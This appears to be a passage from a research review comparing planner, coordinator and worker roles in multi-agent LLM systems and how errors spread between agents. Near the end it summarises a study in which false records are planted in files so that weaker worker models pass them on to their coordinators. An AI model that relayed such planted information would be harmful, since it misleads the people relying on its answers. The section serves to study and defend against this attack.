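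The percentages imply only about 40 tasks per site, so one task changes a site's score by more than 2 percentage points. The scoring may also have favoured the planner. The judge model that gave the training scores read the plans and rewarded coherent planning, and it also graded the final tests on these sites.

### Recovering from other agents' errors

A better planner can help even if the workers make as many mistakes as before. *GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that answers questions about disasters from maps, databases and satellite images. A coordinator, made up of a planner and a progress tracker, directs four workers. The tests used 40 tasks and four combinations of GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1.

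| Roles running GPT-5.1 | Overall score | Final answer | Runs with an error | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.808 | 0.680 | 61.3% | 89.8% |
| Planner | 0.914 | 0.885 | 61.3% | 100% |
| Planner, progress tracker and two workers | 0.964 | 0.952 | 33.8% | 100% |
| All | 0.959 | 0.934 | 28.8% | 100% |

With the stronger planner, just as many runs hit an error, but the system recovered from every one. Stronger workers then prevented many of the errors.

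"Recovered" here means only that the run finished without an unresolved error. The system recovered from most errors even with the weaker planner. The improvement in the final answers is too large for recovery alone to explain, so the plans were probably better too.

The overall score slightly exaggerates the planner's role because 27% of it is a grade for planning. The score for the final answer is more informative. It rose by 0.205 with the planner upgrade and by another 0.067 with the next three upgrades. But Danish and colleagues always upgraded the planner first, so the planner gets credit for fixing failures that better workers could also have fixed.

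Recovery also depends on the planner having a record of earlier steps. Dong and colleagues tested nine pairs of models with different memory settings, allowing more rounds of planning and execution than before. Removing this record from both agents lowered utility by 8 to 40 points. With GPT-5 as the planner and GPT-5-mini as the worker, utility was 85.2% when both had a memory, 69.5% when neither did, and 86.6% when only the planner did.

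They conclude that the worker's memory has little effect. That holds for the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, removing only the worker's memory lowered performance by about 10 points with either worker. They didn't test a system in which only the worker had a memory.

The extra rounds seem to have helped a lot. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini together had scored only 69.4% in the main experiment with the same memory setting. Dong and colleagues didn't give the weakest planners extra rounds, so nobody knows how much of the lost performance a few more attempts would have recovered.

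*Imaging-101* (2026), a test of coding agents on scientific imaging problems, gives some evidence that bad plans are harder to repair than bad code. The agents solved 13 of 29 tasks when their plan was correct and 4 of 28 when it was wrong. They solved 8 of 22 with a correct plan but faulty code modules, and 1 of 6 with correct modules but a wrong plan. Faulty code often produced a visible symptom, such as arrays of mismatched shapes, which the agents could use to work out what to fix. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the plans experimentally, so the agents may simply have planned correctly more often on tasks that were easier for other reasons.

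### A ten-point drop and a collapse

The next table compares experiments that made the same switch in each role, along with *AOrchestra*, which switched only the coordinator. The percentages in brackets show the share of the original successes that the system lost.

| Experiment | Model switch | Switch in the planner or coordinator | Switch in the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PEAR*, Gemini | 2.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash | 64.4 to 33.8 (47%) | 64.4 to 40.8 (37%) |
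| *PEAR*, GPT | GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano | 70.2 to 48.7 (31%) | 70.2 to 71.8 (no loss) |
| *AOrchestra* | Gemini-3-Flash to Qwen3-8B | 80.0 to 57.0 (29%) | Not tested |
| Cai and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 to 27.9 (29%) | 41.8 to 39.2 (6%) |
| *PEAR*, DeepSeek | R1 to V3 | 79.0 to 78.1 (1%) | 79.0 to 75.0 (5%) |

The largest drop in the table cuts the system's successes by about half, but the system still completes a third of its tasks.

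A drop in points can understate the damage if the system would get some tasks right even without a working coordinator. In the search experiment, the answer writer answered 18.58% of the questions correctly on its own, so a complete coordinator failure would probably have left the score near 19%, not zero. With the strong coordinator and the small worker, searching added 20.6 points. Using the weak coordinator removed 11.3 of those points, or 55%. By the same calculation, using the weak worker removed 11% of what searching had added. Similarly, the pipeline in *AOrchestra* beat a single agent by 31 points with the strong coordinator but by only 8 with the weak one.

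*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports that a system for operating Android phones lost 26.1 points when a single agent replaced the team, which removed a whole layer of planning. Removing any other single component made no significant difference. This is evidence that dividing the work was valuable, but it doesn't show how strong the model that divides it has to be.

*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a total collapse. Its system sets up and runs building energy simulations with a coordinator, 11 specialist workers and 72 tools. The researchers tested all 25 pairings of five models in nearly 4,000 runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the coordinator, accuracy was consistently high, even with very small workers. Strong workers helped little when the coordinator was weak. On complex tasks, the accuracy of the 30B model fell from 53.9% to zero.

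That zero is poor evidence about planning ability, since the smaller 1.7B model held up better on the same tasks. Jiang, Xu and Dong ran both models on local hardware and report that the 30B model was more prone to time out, crash or return incomplete responses under heavy load. Their accuracy measure also gives a lot of weight to the coordinator, because it checks whether the system used the expected agents, tools, order of steps and settings. The coordinator decides much of that, especially when it writes instructions for each tool.

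### Gradual decline or a threshold

If performance falls gradually as the planner gets weaker, a builder can save money by accepting slightly lower quality. If performance instead holds steady and then drops sharply, switching to a slightly cheaper model may do no harm, but going one model cheaper still may ruin the results.

The *PEAR* results seem to show a threshold in planner ability, below which performance drops sharply. With GPT-5-mini as the worker, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the planner did not reduce performance, but going down to GPT-5-nano reduced it by 21.5 points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the worker, performance fell 4.6 points when the planner went from 2.5 Pro to 2.5 Flash, and another 30.6 when it went to 2.0 Flash. However, three models per family are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep but continuous decline. The last step down may also be a much larger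 drop in ability than the one before it.

The search experiment, which tested six coordinators, shows a more gradual change. The score barely moved between the 1.7B and 4B coordinators, then rose with every larger model. There is no sign that the coordinator stops mattering above a certain size.

Both patterns could arise if each task requires a different minimum ability from the planner. A small model may be able to divide a comparison by city but not to plan for a question whose second step depends on the answer to the first. As the planner gets weaker, the average score over many tasks would then fall gradually if these minimums are spread out, and suddenly if many of them are about the same. Results on separate question collections fit this explanation. Going from a 1.7B to a 32B coordinator raised the judge model's score by 14 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions take several steps,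 but didn't raise it on the single-step questions in PopQA.

Individual runs in *OptAgent* also tended to succeed or fail outright. Half had an accuracy above 70%, 46.1% were below 30%, and only 3.8% fell in between. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring, because some tasks called for a single tool and the system's choice could only be right or wrong.

In the system tested in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, whether the coordinator reasoned before delegating mattered far more than its size. The 8B coordinator that reasoned step by step did at least as well on GAIA as a 32B coordinator in a setup where every agent reasoned (21.2 to 23.6). When the coordinator did not reason, one combination scored only 7.9.

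A capability threshold could also help explain why the weaker coordinator did so little harm in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B may have been capable enough for its job, while Qwen3-1.7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been capable enough for theirs.

### Format errors and obedient workers

A weak planner can fail because of formatting errors even when its plan is sound. *PEAR* required the planner to return its whole plan in JSON, a strict data format, with exact tool names and with dates in a fixed format. A misplaced quotation mark could therefore cause a model to fail a task it understood perfectly. The coordinator in the search system had to put all its sub-questions inside a single marked block. Neither study reports how often weak models broke these rules.

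Format errors probably weren't the main problem in the search system. Even with the 1.7B model as both coordinator and worker, the system scored 9 points higher than the answer writer did from its own knowledge, so many of the sub-questions must have been usable. The sub-question about the earl's mother was also well formed.

*PEAR* provides less evidence. Its workers are language models and might cope with a slightly malformed plan, so the scores alone can't distinguish bad formatting from bad planning. Researchers could distinguish them by counting the unreadable plans, or by having software correct the format before the worker sees the plan.

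The way a planner works can also greatly affect its score. In *OptAgent*, the share of correct tools rose from 22% to 69% with the same models when the coordinator first made a rough plan and then filled in the details, instead of doing both at once. The *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model overall, was the worst planner in a two-stage question-answering system. Ministral 3 8B, a much smaller model, was the best because it handed work to the next agent more reliably.

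The rules for workers also matter. *PEAR* instructed its workers to carry out every step exactly in the given order. If a tool failed, the worker had to mark that result as pending and continue. Even a capable worker has little chance to rescue a bad plan under these rules, which may be why a better worker didn't help when GPT-5-nano was the planner. Utility was 9 points lower with GPT-5-mini as the worker than with GPT-5-nano, and Dong and colleagues don't explain the drop.

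The search workers had even less freedom, since they saw only their own sub-questions. The actor in *Planner Matters!* could see the user's whole task and the current screen, although it was still told to follow the plan step by step. It mattered nearly as much as the planner, perhaps because it had more information to use well. But the Gemini workers in *PEAR* also mattered a great deal under much stricter rules, so the workers' freedom can't be the whole explanation.

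None of these experiments tested the same weak planner both with workers that had to obey it and with workers that could question it. Part of the planner's apparent importance may therefore come from the instructions given to the workers.

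## Experiments in which another agent matters most

In several of the experiments above, the plan determined most of the answer, and a weak planner did the most damage. When a task leaves more for the workers to find out, a weak worker can do far more harm than a weak planner.

### The same two roles in five domains

Jiang and colleagues compared the planner and executor roles using AgentCARD, a benchmark that pairs the two on tasks from five existing tests. The tasks are queries to a simulated hospital records system (MedAgentBench), questions about company filings (FinanceBench), olympiad mathematics with Python (IMO-AnswerBench), open-ended tool use (MCP-Atlas) and bugs in real software (SWEBench-Lite). On each test they tried all 16 pairings of four hosted models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7), along with some pairs of open-weight models.

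The planner writes its plan once, before any tool runs, and never sees the results. Its instructions require an exact tool and exact arguments for every step, so that the executor needs "ZERO judgment calls". The executor has to follow the plan, but it may try another tool if a call fails and work out values the plan left out. Each agent's instructions are the same in all five domains.

To find the critical role, Jiang and colleagues took a weaker and a stronger model and ran all four combinations. On FinanceBench, with Qwen3.5-4B as the weaker model and Qwen3.5-27B as the stronger, the results were:

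| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Strong planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

They then calculated each role's Shapley value, which here is the average of the effects of upgrading that role first and upgrading it second. Upgrading the planner first changes accuracy by 20.0 − 28.7 = −8.7 points, and upgrading it after the executor changes accuracy by 57.3 − 60.0 = −2.7 points, so its Shapley value is −5.7. Upgrading the executor adds 31.3 points if done first and 37.3 if done second, so its Shapley value is +34.3.

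With the strong model in both roles, downgrading the executor would lower the score by 37.3 points, while downgrading the planner would raise it by 2.7. The small planner with the larger executor also beat all 16 pairings of the four big models, and the best of those pairings reached 54.7%.

Jiang and colleagues don't explain why the larger planner did worse. It may have committed the executor to particular searches before any agent had opened the documents, but the loss could also be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, which would give each role score a margin of error of about 7 points. That could account for the planner's −5.7 but is far too small to explain the executor's 34.3.

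The next table gives the planner's score, then the executor's, for each of the five domains. The hosted pair is MiniMax-M2.7 and the stronger GLM-5.1. The mixed column combines hosted planners with open-weight executors.

| Domain | Open-weight pair | Hosted pair | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records | 29.0 / 3.0 | 11.7 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Financial documents | −5.7 / 34.3 | 0.0 / 6.0 | 6.7 / 9.4 |
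| Mathematics | −3.1 / 28.1 | 0.0 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 8.1 |
| Open tool use | −1.5 / 12.6 | 1.4 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 5.9 |
| Software repair (Qwen) | 20.0 / −0.5 | 25.3 / 22.6 | 8.9 / 0.4 |
| Software repair (GPT-OSS) | 12.8 / 5.0 | – | – |

The planner is critical in clinical records, and the executor is critical in financial documents, mathematics and open tool use. In software repair, which agent is critical depends on how strong the models are. Upgrading the planner produced most or all of the improvement with the open-weight models, but upgrading the planner and upgrading the executor helped about equally with the hosted pair.

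As Jiang and colleagues emphasise, no column of the table reverses a domain's verdict, but many of the differences outside the first column are small. The MedAgentBench percentages are consistent with a test of only 50 or 60 tasks, in which case one task is worth about 2 points and a typical score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The margins of 2 to 3 points that Jiang and colleagues report therefore look too narrow. The mixed results for open tool use are also inconsistent. The role scores are based on a 67.0% success rate for GLM-5.1 planning for Qwen3.5-27B, but the full table of pairings gives 28.4%. With the lower figure, upgrading either role would reduce success on average.

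Across the 16 pairings on clinical records, the choice of executor made more difference than the choice of planner. The best and worst executors differed by 21 points when averaged over the four planners, while the best and worst planners differed by 16 when averaged over the four executors. The planner was critical for the small Qwen models, but a strong enough executor made the choice of planner fairly unimportant. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the executor, accuracy was between 86.7% and 93.3% whichever model planned. Software repair is the only one of the five domains in which the choice of planner made more difference by the same calculation (23 points against 14).

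### When two models trade places

Role scores assume that one model is simply stronger than the other. The software repair results show how badly that assumption can fail.

| Planner | GPT-5.4 executes | Claude Opus 4.6 executes | MiniMax-M2.7 executes | GLM-5.1 executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 66.4% | 60.1% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.1% | 49.1% | 20.2% | 52.0% |
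| GLM-5.1 | 60.0% | 65.8% | 54.7% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 gave the best result in the table, 8 points above the best team that used one model for both roles. When MiniMax-M2.7 planned for GPT-5.4, the pair solved 48.1%, 20 points below GPT-5.4 in both roles.

Jiang and colleagues report this as a gain of 44.0 points turning into a loss of 8.1. Their baseline is the result of spending the same money on the two single-model teams, with the tasks split between them. The 44-point gain is so large partly because the mixed team is cheap, so the same budget would mostly buy runs of MiniMax-M2.7 alone, which solves one task in five.

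The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 are more surprising, because each model solves about two thirds of the tasks alone. Together they solved 65.8% when GLM-5.1 planned and Claude carried out the plans, but 32.0% when they swapped roles. GLM-5.1 did better with much smaller planners. It solved 72.0% with plans from GPT-OSS-20B, which solved only 8.1% when it carried out its own plans.

The planner can also matter a lot in a domain where the executor is supposed to be critical. On open tool use, Claude as the executor succeeded on 35.4% of tasks with GPT-5.4's plans and on 79.1% with GLM-5.1's. So a role score describes one particular upgrade, and a different pair of models could produce a different result.

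### A small model in the last role

Systems without a planner can have a critical agent too. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (Hou, Fang and Wang, 2026) used hospital records to predict deaths and readmissions. One analyst compares the patient with a similar patient who had the outcome, and another with a similar patient who didn't. An integrator reads both comparisons and estimates the probability of the outcome, and the system flags the patient if that probability is above 0.5. The large model was GPT-OSS-120B and the small one was Qwen2.5-7B.

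In a test on 100 patients from the MIMIC-IV dataset, the team with the large model in every role flagged 13.0% of the patients who died. Replacing only the integrator with the small model raised this to 64.8%, while replacing only the analysts lowered it to 11.1%. With the small integrator, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 38.5 to 57.4. This team performed best of all the combinations.

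But the small integrator flagged more patients of every kind, without judging risk any better. The share of survivors correctly left unflagged fell from 80.4% to 50.0%. Lowering the large integrator's cutoff would probably have had much the same effect. On the full test set, the system's ability to rank patients by risk fell slightly, from 0.730 to 0.706 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the older MIMIC-III dataset, where only 5.4% of the patients died, switching to the small integrator lowered F1 from 46.9 to 30.2.

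The large analysts may not have added much either. On the full MIMIC-IV test, a team with the small model in every role had an F1 of 58.0, against 58.8 for the mixed team.

The switch also changed the integrator's access to search. The large integrator was required to search for medical evidence, while the small integrator in the mixed team had no search tool. In the 100-patient test, a team with a small integrator flagged only 18.5% of the deaths when the small model also handled the search. Hou and colleagues call the integrator the deciding factor, but its effect depended on which model handled the search.

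### Memory, reading and robot arms

*Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) splits a long document search among three agents. A retrieval agent chooses the next search, a memory agent records what the system has found and updates the direction of the search, and an auditor decides whether there is enough evidence to stop. On the research questions in BrowseComp-Plus, the complete system ended with 57.8% of the relevant documents. Removing the memory agent lowered that share by 13.1 points, and removing the auditor lowered it by 5.7.

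They also kept GPT-OSS-20B as the retrieval agent and varied the models behind the other two. The best choice depended on the metric:

| What the metric counts | Best memory model | Best auditor model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents in the final set | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 66.6% |
| Documents in the final set that directly support the answer | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0% |
| Relevant documents found at any point | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-14B | 71.0% |

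Better models in the two supporting roles raised the first score by almost 9 points, so the agent that chooses the searches wasn't the only one limiting performance. The differences between the winning assignments are less certain. With GPT-OSS-20B in every role, the first score ranged from 55.0% to 61.5% across three random seeds, and the best of many combinations tends to look better than it is. The experiment also doesn't show how all three roles rank, because it never varied the retrieval agent alone. The memory agent does some planning when it updates the search direction, so it isn't purely a worker.

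He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, studied a simpler division of labour, in which one model condenses a long document and another answers a question from the condensed text. On questions about patient histories, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter condensing model with a 7-billion-parameter one made the system about 1.6 times as accurate. Enlarging the answering model from 70 to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by at most 12%, and on FinanceBench by at most 1%.

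These figures exaggerate the difference between the roles, because the smallest reader was tiny and the smaller answering model was already large. He and colleagues found that the answering model's size stopped mattering much only somewhere between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Still, the reader can ruin the result by leaving out information. In about two thirds of its errors, the condensed text contained no answer or lacked details the answer needed, and no later model could recover what was missing without the document.

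A robot experiment shows that a planner can be essential even when better plans would not prevent failures. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language model planning for a robot arm with a script that always gave the correct plan. In 60 matched pairs of trials, some with physical or sensor faults, both planners had the same result in every pair and succeeded 55% of the time, so better plans could not have prevented the failures in the other 45%. In another 15 pairs, the researchers corrupted the language model's plans. The totals imply that it then failed every time, while the script always succeeded.

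### What predicts the critical agent

Four features of a task and its pipeline seem to explain most of these results: how hard each agent's reasoning is, how many steps the worker takes, how much the plan leaves open, and whether the worker can repair a bad plan.

The difficulty of the reasoning probably matters most, because a weaker model does little harm in an easy job. Jiang and colleagues point out that each clinical records task depends on choosing one correct request to the records system, which the planner can do in advance. With financial documents, the planner can say which filing to open, but the executor has to find the right figures and use them sensibly. Work by He and colleagues shows a similar contrast. Making the answering model larger helped little when it only had to answer, but larger models consistently produced better reports in a research system where the model also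 divided the task and combined the findings.

A long trajectory gives a weak worker more chances to go wrong. In one FinanceBench run, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per task and the executor read about 239,000. The executor's cost relative to the planner's roughly measures how much longer the executor works. The typical ratio was 2 in clinical records, 4 in software repair, 6 in financial documents, 10 in open tool use and 14 in mathematics. The executor is critical only in the three domains with the highest ratios. In the search experiment by Cai and colleagues, by contrast, even the large DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed an average of only 1.7 searches per sub-question.

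The builder partly controls how much the plan leaves open. The system in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) hides the overall task from its executors and gives each a simple, well-defined part, so its designers could use the small model GPT-4o-mini as the executor. This makes the executors cheaper to run but moves the difficult decisions to the planner. A builder can't always settle everything in the plan, though. Jiang and colleagues told every planner to leave no choices open, and on FinanceBench nearly all the benefit still came from the executor, presumably because nobody can specify how to use a page before reading it.

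A planner is less critical when the worker can repair bad plans, and a worker that can plan for itself may hardly need a separate planner. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent to a planner-executor pair running the same model. The separate planner helped modestly with weaker models but made almost no overall difference with Claude Opus 4.6.

Letting workers depart from the plan isn't enough, however. In the building-energy system that Jiang, Xu and Dong tested, workers running larger models than the coordinator departed from its plan more often, and accuracy was 2 to 38 points lower when workers departed from the plan. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which rewards using the expected tools in the expected order. Workers may also depart from a plan mostly when it is already failing. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that a strong worker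 will make up for a weak coordinator.

### Testing the explanation

Some of these features come from the same experiments they are supposed to explain, so fitting those experiments is weak evidence for them. The planner-dominant experiments are a better test, and so is software repair, which fits neither pattern neatly.

| Experiment | Relevant features | Expected critical agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
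| Factual search (Cai and colleagues) | Linking the facts is hard; workers do one or two searches and can't see the question | Coordinator | Coordinator, by a wide margin |
| Office tasks (*PEAR*) | The planner inspects the data and sets every tool's arguments; workers must obey | Planner | Planner with GPT models, roughly equal with Gemini, weakly the worker with Claude and DeepSeek |
| Live websites (*Planner Matters!*) | The actor takes many steps and sees the whole task | Neither by much | Planner, by a modest margin |
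| Teams with fixed roles (Lu and colleagues) | The coordinator fills in one sub-task per worker | A worker | Changing the coordinator's model made little difference |
| Software repair (AgentCARD) | The executor edits and tests code over many steps | Executor | Planner with open-weight models, both with the hosted pair |

The explanation fits the results from factual search, live websites and fixed-role teams. It also fits *E³-Orch* (2026), in which replacing 7-billion-parameter executors with GPT-5-mini improved every coordination method tested. But *E³-Orch* made no comparable change to the coordinators, so it can't show which role mattered more.

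The result in *PEAR* is harder to explain. Dong and colleagues used the same tasks and strict rules for every model family, yet the critical role varied between families, so the difference must come from the models or from noise. A description of the pipeline can therefore suggest where to look for the bottleneck, but the builder still has to test the particular models.

Software repair goes against the prediction. A weak executor should have done the most damage, because execution is long and the executor can see the code. The reason may be that the hardest part is finding the right place to change, which is the planner's job, or that both open-weight executors were too weak to benefit from an upgrade. Results with GPT-OSS-20B as the planner support the second explanation, since GLM-5.1 solved 72.0% of the tasks with its plans and GPT-OSS-120B solved only 6.8%.

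### Comparisons that remain confounded

For the open-weight scores in AgentCARD, Jiang and colleagues used Qwen models for clinical records and financial documents, but GPT-OSS models for mathematics and open tool use. Part of the apparent difference between domains could therefore be a difference between model families. The comparison between clinical records and financial documents avoids this problem because the models, instructions and software were the same. The planner's score falls from 29.0 on clinical records to −5.7 on financial documents, while the executor's rises from 3.0 to 34.3. This is probably the best evidence that the task itself can change which agent is critical.

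AgentCARD and the search experiment are harder to compare because both the tasks and the roles differ. The coordinator that Cai and colleagues tested reads each report and can send out more questions, whereas the AgentCARD planner finishes before the executor starts. Seeing results gives a coordinator more chances to help or do harm. Nobody has run both kinds of planner on the same tasks with the same models.

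The search experiment also lacks one of the four combinations needed for a Shapley value, the weakest coordinator with a strong worker. AgentCARD's results for open tool use show how misleading such an omission can be. With all four combinations, the planner's Shapley value is −1.5 and the executor's is 12.6. Without the combination of a weak planner and a strong executor, the roles would look about equally important, because upgrading the planner with a weak executor adds 5.9 points and upgrading the executor with a strong planner adds 5.2.

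The gap in the search experiment is much wider, at 11.3 points against 2.6, so the missing combination is less likely to change the conclusion. The two roles would have equal Shapley values only if a strong worker raised the weakest coordinator's score from 27.9% to 39.2%. That seems unlikely when the worker sees only the sub-question, though a strong worker could still have helped more under a weak coordinator than under a strong one.

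## What central coordination contains and what it exposes

A coordinator that reads the workers' reports before using them can keep a wrong figure out of the answer. But the answer then depends on the coordinator's judgement, and often no other agent checks for errors that the coordinator misses or introduces. Central coordination therefore makes a pipeline more reliable only if the coordinator prevents more failures than it causes.

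### When a checking coordinator is worth having

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for the failures that a coordinator can prevent. Suppose *n* workers each make an error with probability *p*, independently of one another, and a single uncaught error spoils the result. If the coordinator catches each error with probability *d*, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

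If three workers each make errors 5% of the time and nobody checks their reports, the system fails 14.3% of the time. A coordinator that catches 90% of errors lowers this to 1.5%. Agents in Kraishan's experiment noticed only 58.8% of plausible wrong values, and a coordinator that caught errors at that rate would lower the failure rate to 6.1%.

The formula assumes that the coordinator fixes every error it catches and makes none of its own. If it also spoils a share *q* of tasks, for example by dividing them wrongly, the chance of success becomes (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ. Compared with a system whose software hands out fixed parts and joins the results, the better checker in this example is worth having if it spoils fewer than 13% of tasks, and the worse one if it spoils fewer than about 9%. If the task needs an agent to divide it, the builder can't avoid *q* by leaving out the checking.

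### How errors spread in different topologies

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four topologies introduced earlier. The final version of their study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and either a topology or the single agent. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the six benchmarks included financial analysis, web research and software repair. Every system had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. Each centralised team had one coordinator and three workers.

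The study's most striking result is a measure of "error amplification", which Kim and colleagues set at 1 for a single agent.

| System | Error amplification | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% |

Independent teams fail on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate of 53.4%, and centralised teams fail on 53.7%, 1.01 times that rate. The 17-fold amplification for independent teams can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already fails on more than half the tasks. In a January 2026 summary of an earlier version, Kim and colleagues make it sound as if it does, describing amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake "propagates to the final result".

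The final version defines amplification differently. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the tokens in the agents' logs to indicate how far coordination failures compound while the agents interact. It doesn't measure how often a run ends in a wrong answer. Once they accounted for other properties of the systems, amplification by itself no longer predicted success, though it was associated with lower success on tasks that a single agent already did well. But they used only one amplification figure per topology for all six benchmarks, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other differences between topologies.

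Their counts of specific errors are better evidence that checking works. The rate of omissions, where agents ignored information established earlier in the task, was 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. The rate of logical contradictions was 12.3% to 18.7% at baseline, 16.8% in independent teams and 9.1% in centralised ones.

Decentralised teams, in which agents check one another, did nearly as well, at 11.2% for omissions and 11.5% for contradictions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking the work, whether or not a coordinator does it. Adding connections between agents can also create new errors. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over tasks, was 1.8% in centralised teams but 12.4% in hybrid ones.

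Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed strong and weak models, and the results show how much a centralised team depends on each role. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus research questions.

| Strong and weak model | Strong in every role | Weak coordinator only | Weak workers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 43% | 42% | 37% |
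| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 37% | 23% | 18% |

Downgrading the workers did slightly more harm than downgrading the coordinator in all three families, although the gaps of 2 to 5 points could be due to chance. A strong coordinator didn't make up for weak workers. (One of the study's charts puts the all-strong Claude team at 32% instead of 43%, so the Claude row is less certain.)

Decentralised teams were much less sensitive to the weak model. Using it for one or two of their three agents changed accuracy by −6 to +6 points. These teams discuss the question and then vote, so a strong member may outweigh a weak one. A centralised team has no such protection from a weak coordinator, and even a strong coordinator can't report evidence that weak workers never found.

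### Faulty agents in three structures

In an earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages before other agents read them. They tested the systems on code generation, maths, translation and judging texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

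| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent directs or judges others, which also talk to one another | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to one another | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both methods of introducing errors. The size of the hierarchical drop is less certain, because the study's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which can't average 5.5%.

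Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of the hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several attempts at the same sub-task. In one of these systems, two agents debate and a third judges. If one debater is wrong, the judge can still choose the other's answer. The research assistant's coordinator is in a weaker position. Each city has only one worker, so the coordinator has no second report on Turin to compare with the first.

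The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because the systems also differed in how easily the faulty agent could be replaced and in which tasks they ran. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the one that wrote the code, while in the debate system it was one of two debaters. One linear and one flat system ran only the coding task, where errors did the most damage, while both hierarchical systems ran all four tasks.

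The faulty agent in the main experiment was never the judge or coordinator. Huang and colleagues tested faults in higher-level agents separately, in a flat and a linear system. In one system, the coding score was 25.3 when the agent that gave instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent that followed them was. In the other, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Each gap is only seven or eight problems on a test of 164, but both suggest that a fault does more damage in the agent that hands out the work. Nobody made the judge in a hierarchical system faulty, which would have directly tested what central coordination exposes.

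The checking agents were also easy to mislead. In one example, an agent spotted a bug in some code but accepted the same code when a comment said the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems. They also found that encouraging agents to challenge one another, or adding an inspector, recovered much of the lost performance.

Later studies support checking but not the earlier ranking of structures. Kim and colleagues also found fewer errors where agents check one another's work. But when Zhou and colleagues disrupted messages between agents, the flat structure did far better than the hierarchical one, whose checking agent often had no reliable work to check.

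A hub can also help an error spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors somewhat like an infection. An error initially spreads if the rate at which agents pass it on, multiplied by a measure of how connected the team is, exceeds the rate at which they drop it. In the paper's experiments, errors quickly reached their maximum spread in teams with a hub, but accumulated more slowly in decentralised teams. This is compatible with the results from Huang and colleagues, since a judge stops a wrong answer by rejecting it, but a hub that accepts one can pass it to every other agent.

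### False claims from a weaker worker

The errors discussed so far were accidents or faults in the agents themselves, but an attacker can also plant false information where an agent will read it. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested whether a strong coordinator protects a system when a weaker model reads the planted information.

The experiments used two commercial coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, and a simple test system built for the study. Each answered questions about fictional facts from a collection of files. The collection included the correct record and one or more false ones, which a careful reader could recognise as suspicious. The coordinator either read the files itself or had to rely on another agent's report. The table shows how often the system gave the false answer to a question it answered correctly when all the records were genuine.

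| System and false material | Coordinator reads the files | Equally strong worker reads them | Weaker worker reads them | Weaker model works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false record | 0.6% | 0% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude Code, several false records | 0.6% | 0% | 41.7% | 75.6% |
| Codex, one false record | 0% | 0.6% | 24.4% | 32.2% |
| Test system, several false records | 0% | 2.0% | 61.4% | Not tested |

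In Claude Code, the coordinator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker worker was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The harm came mostly from the worker being weaker rather than from delegation itself, since the failure rate stayed near zero when the worker was as strong as the coordinator.

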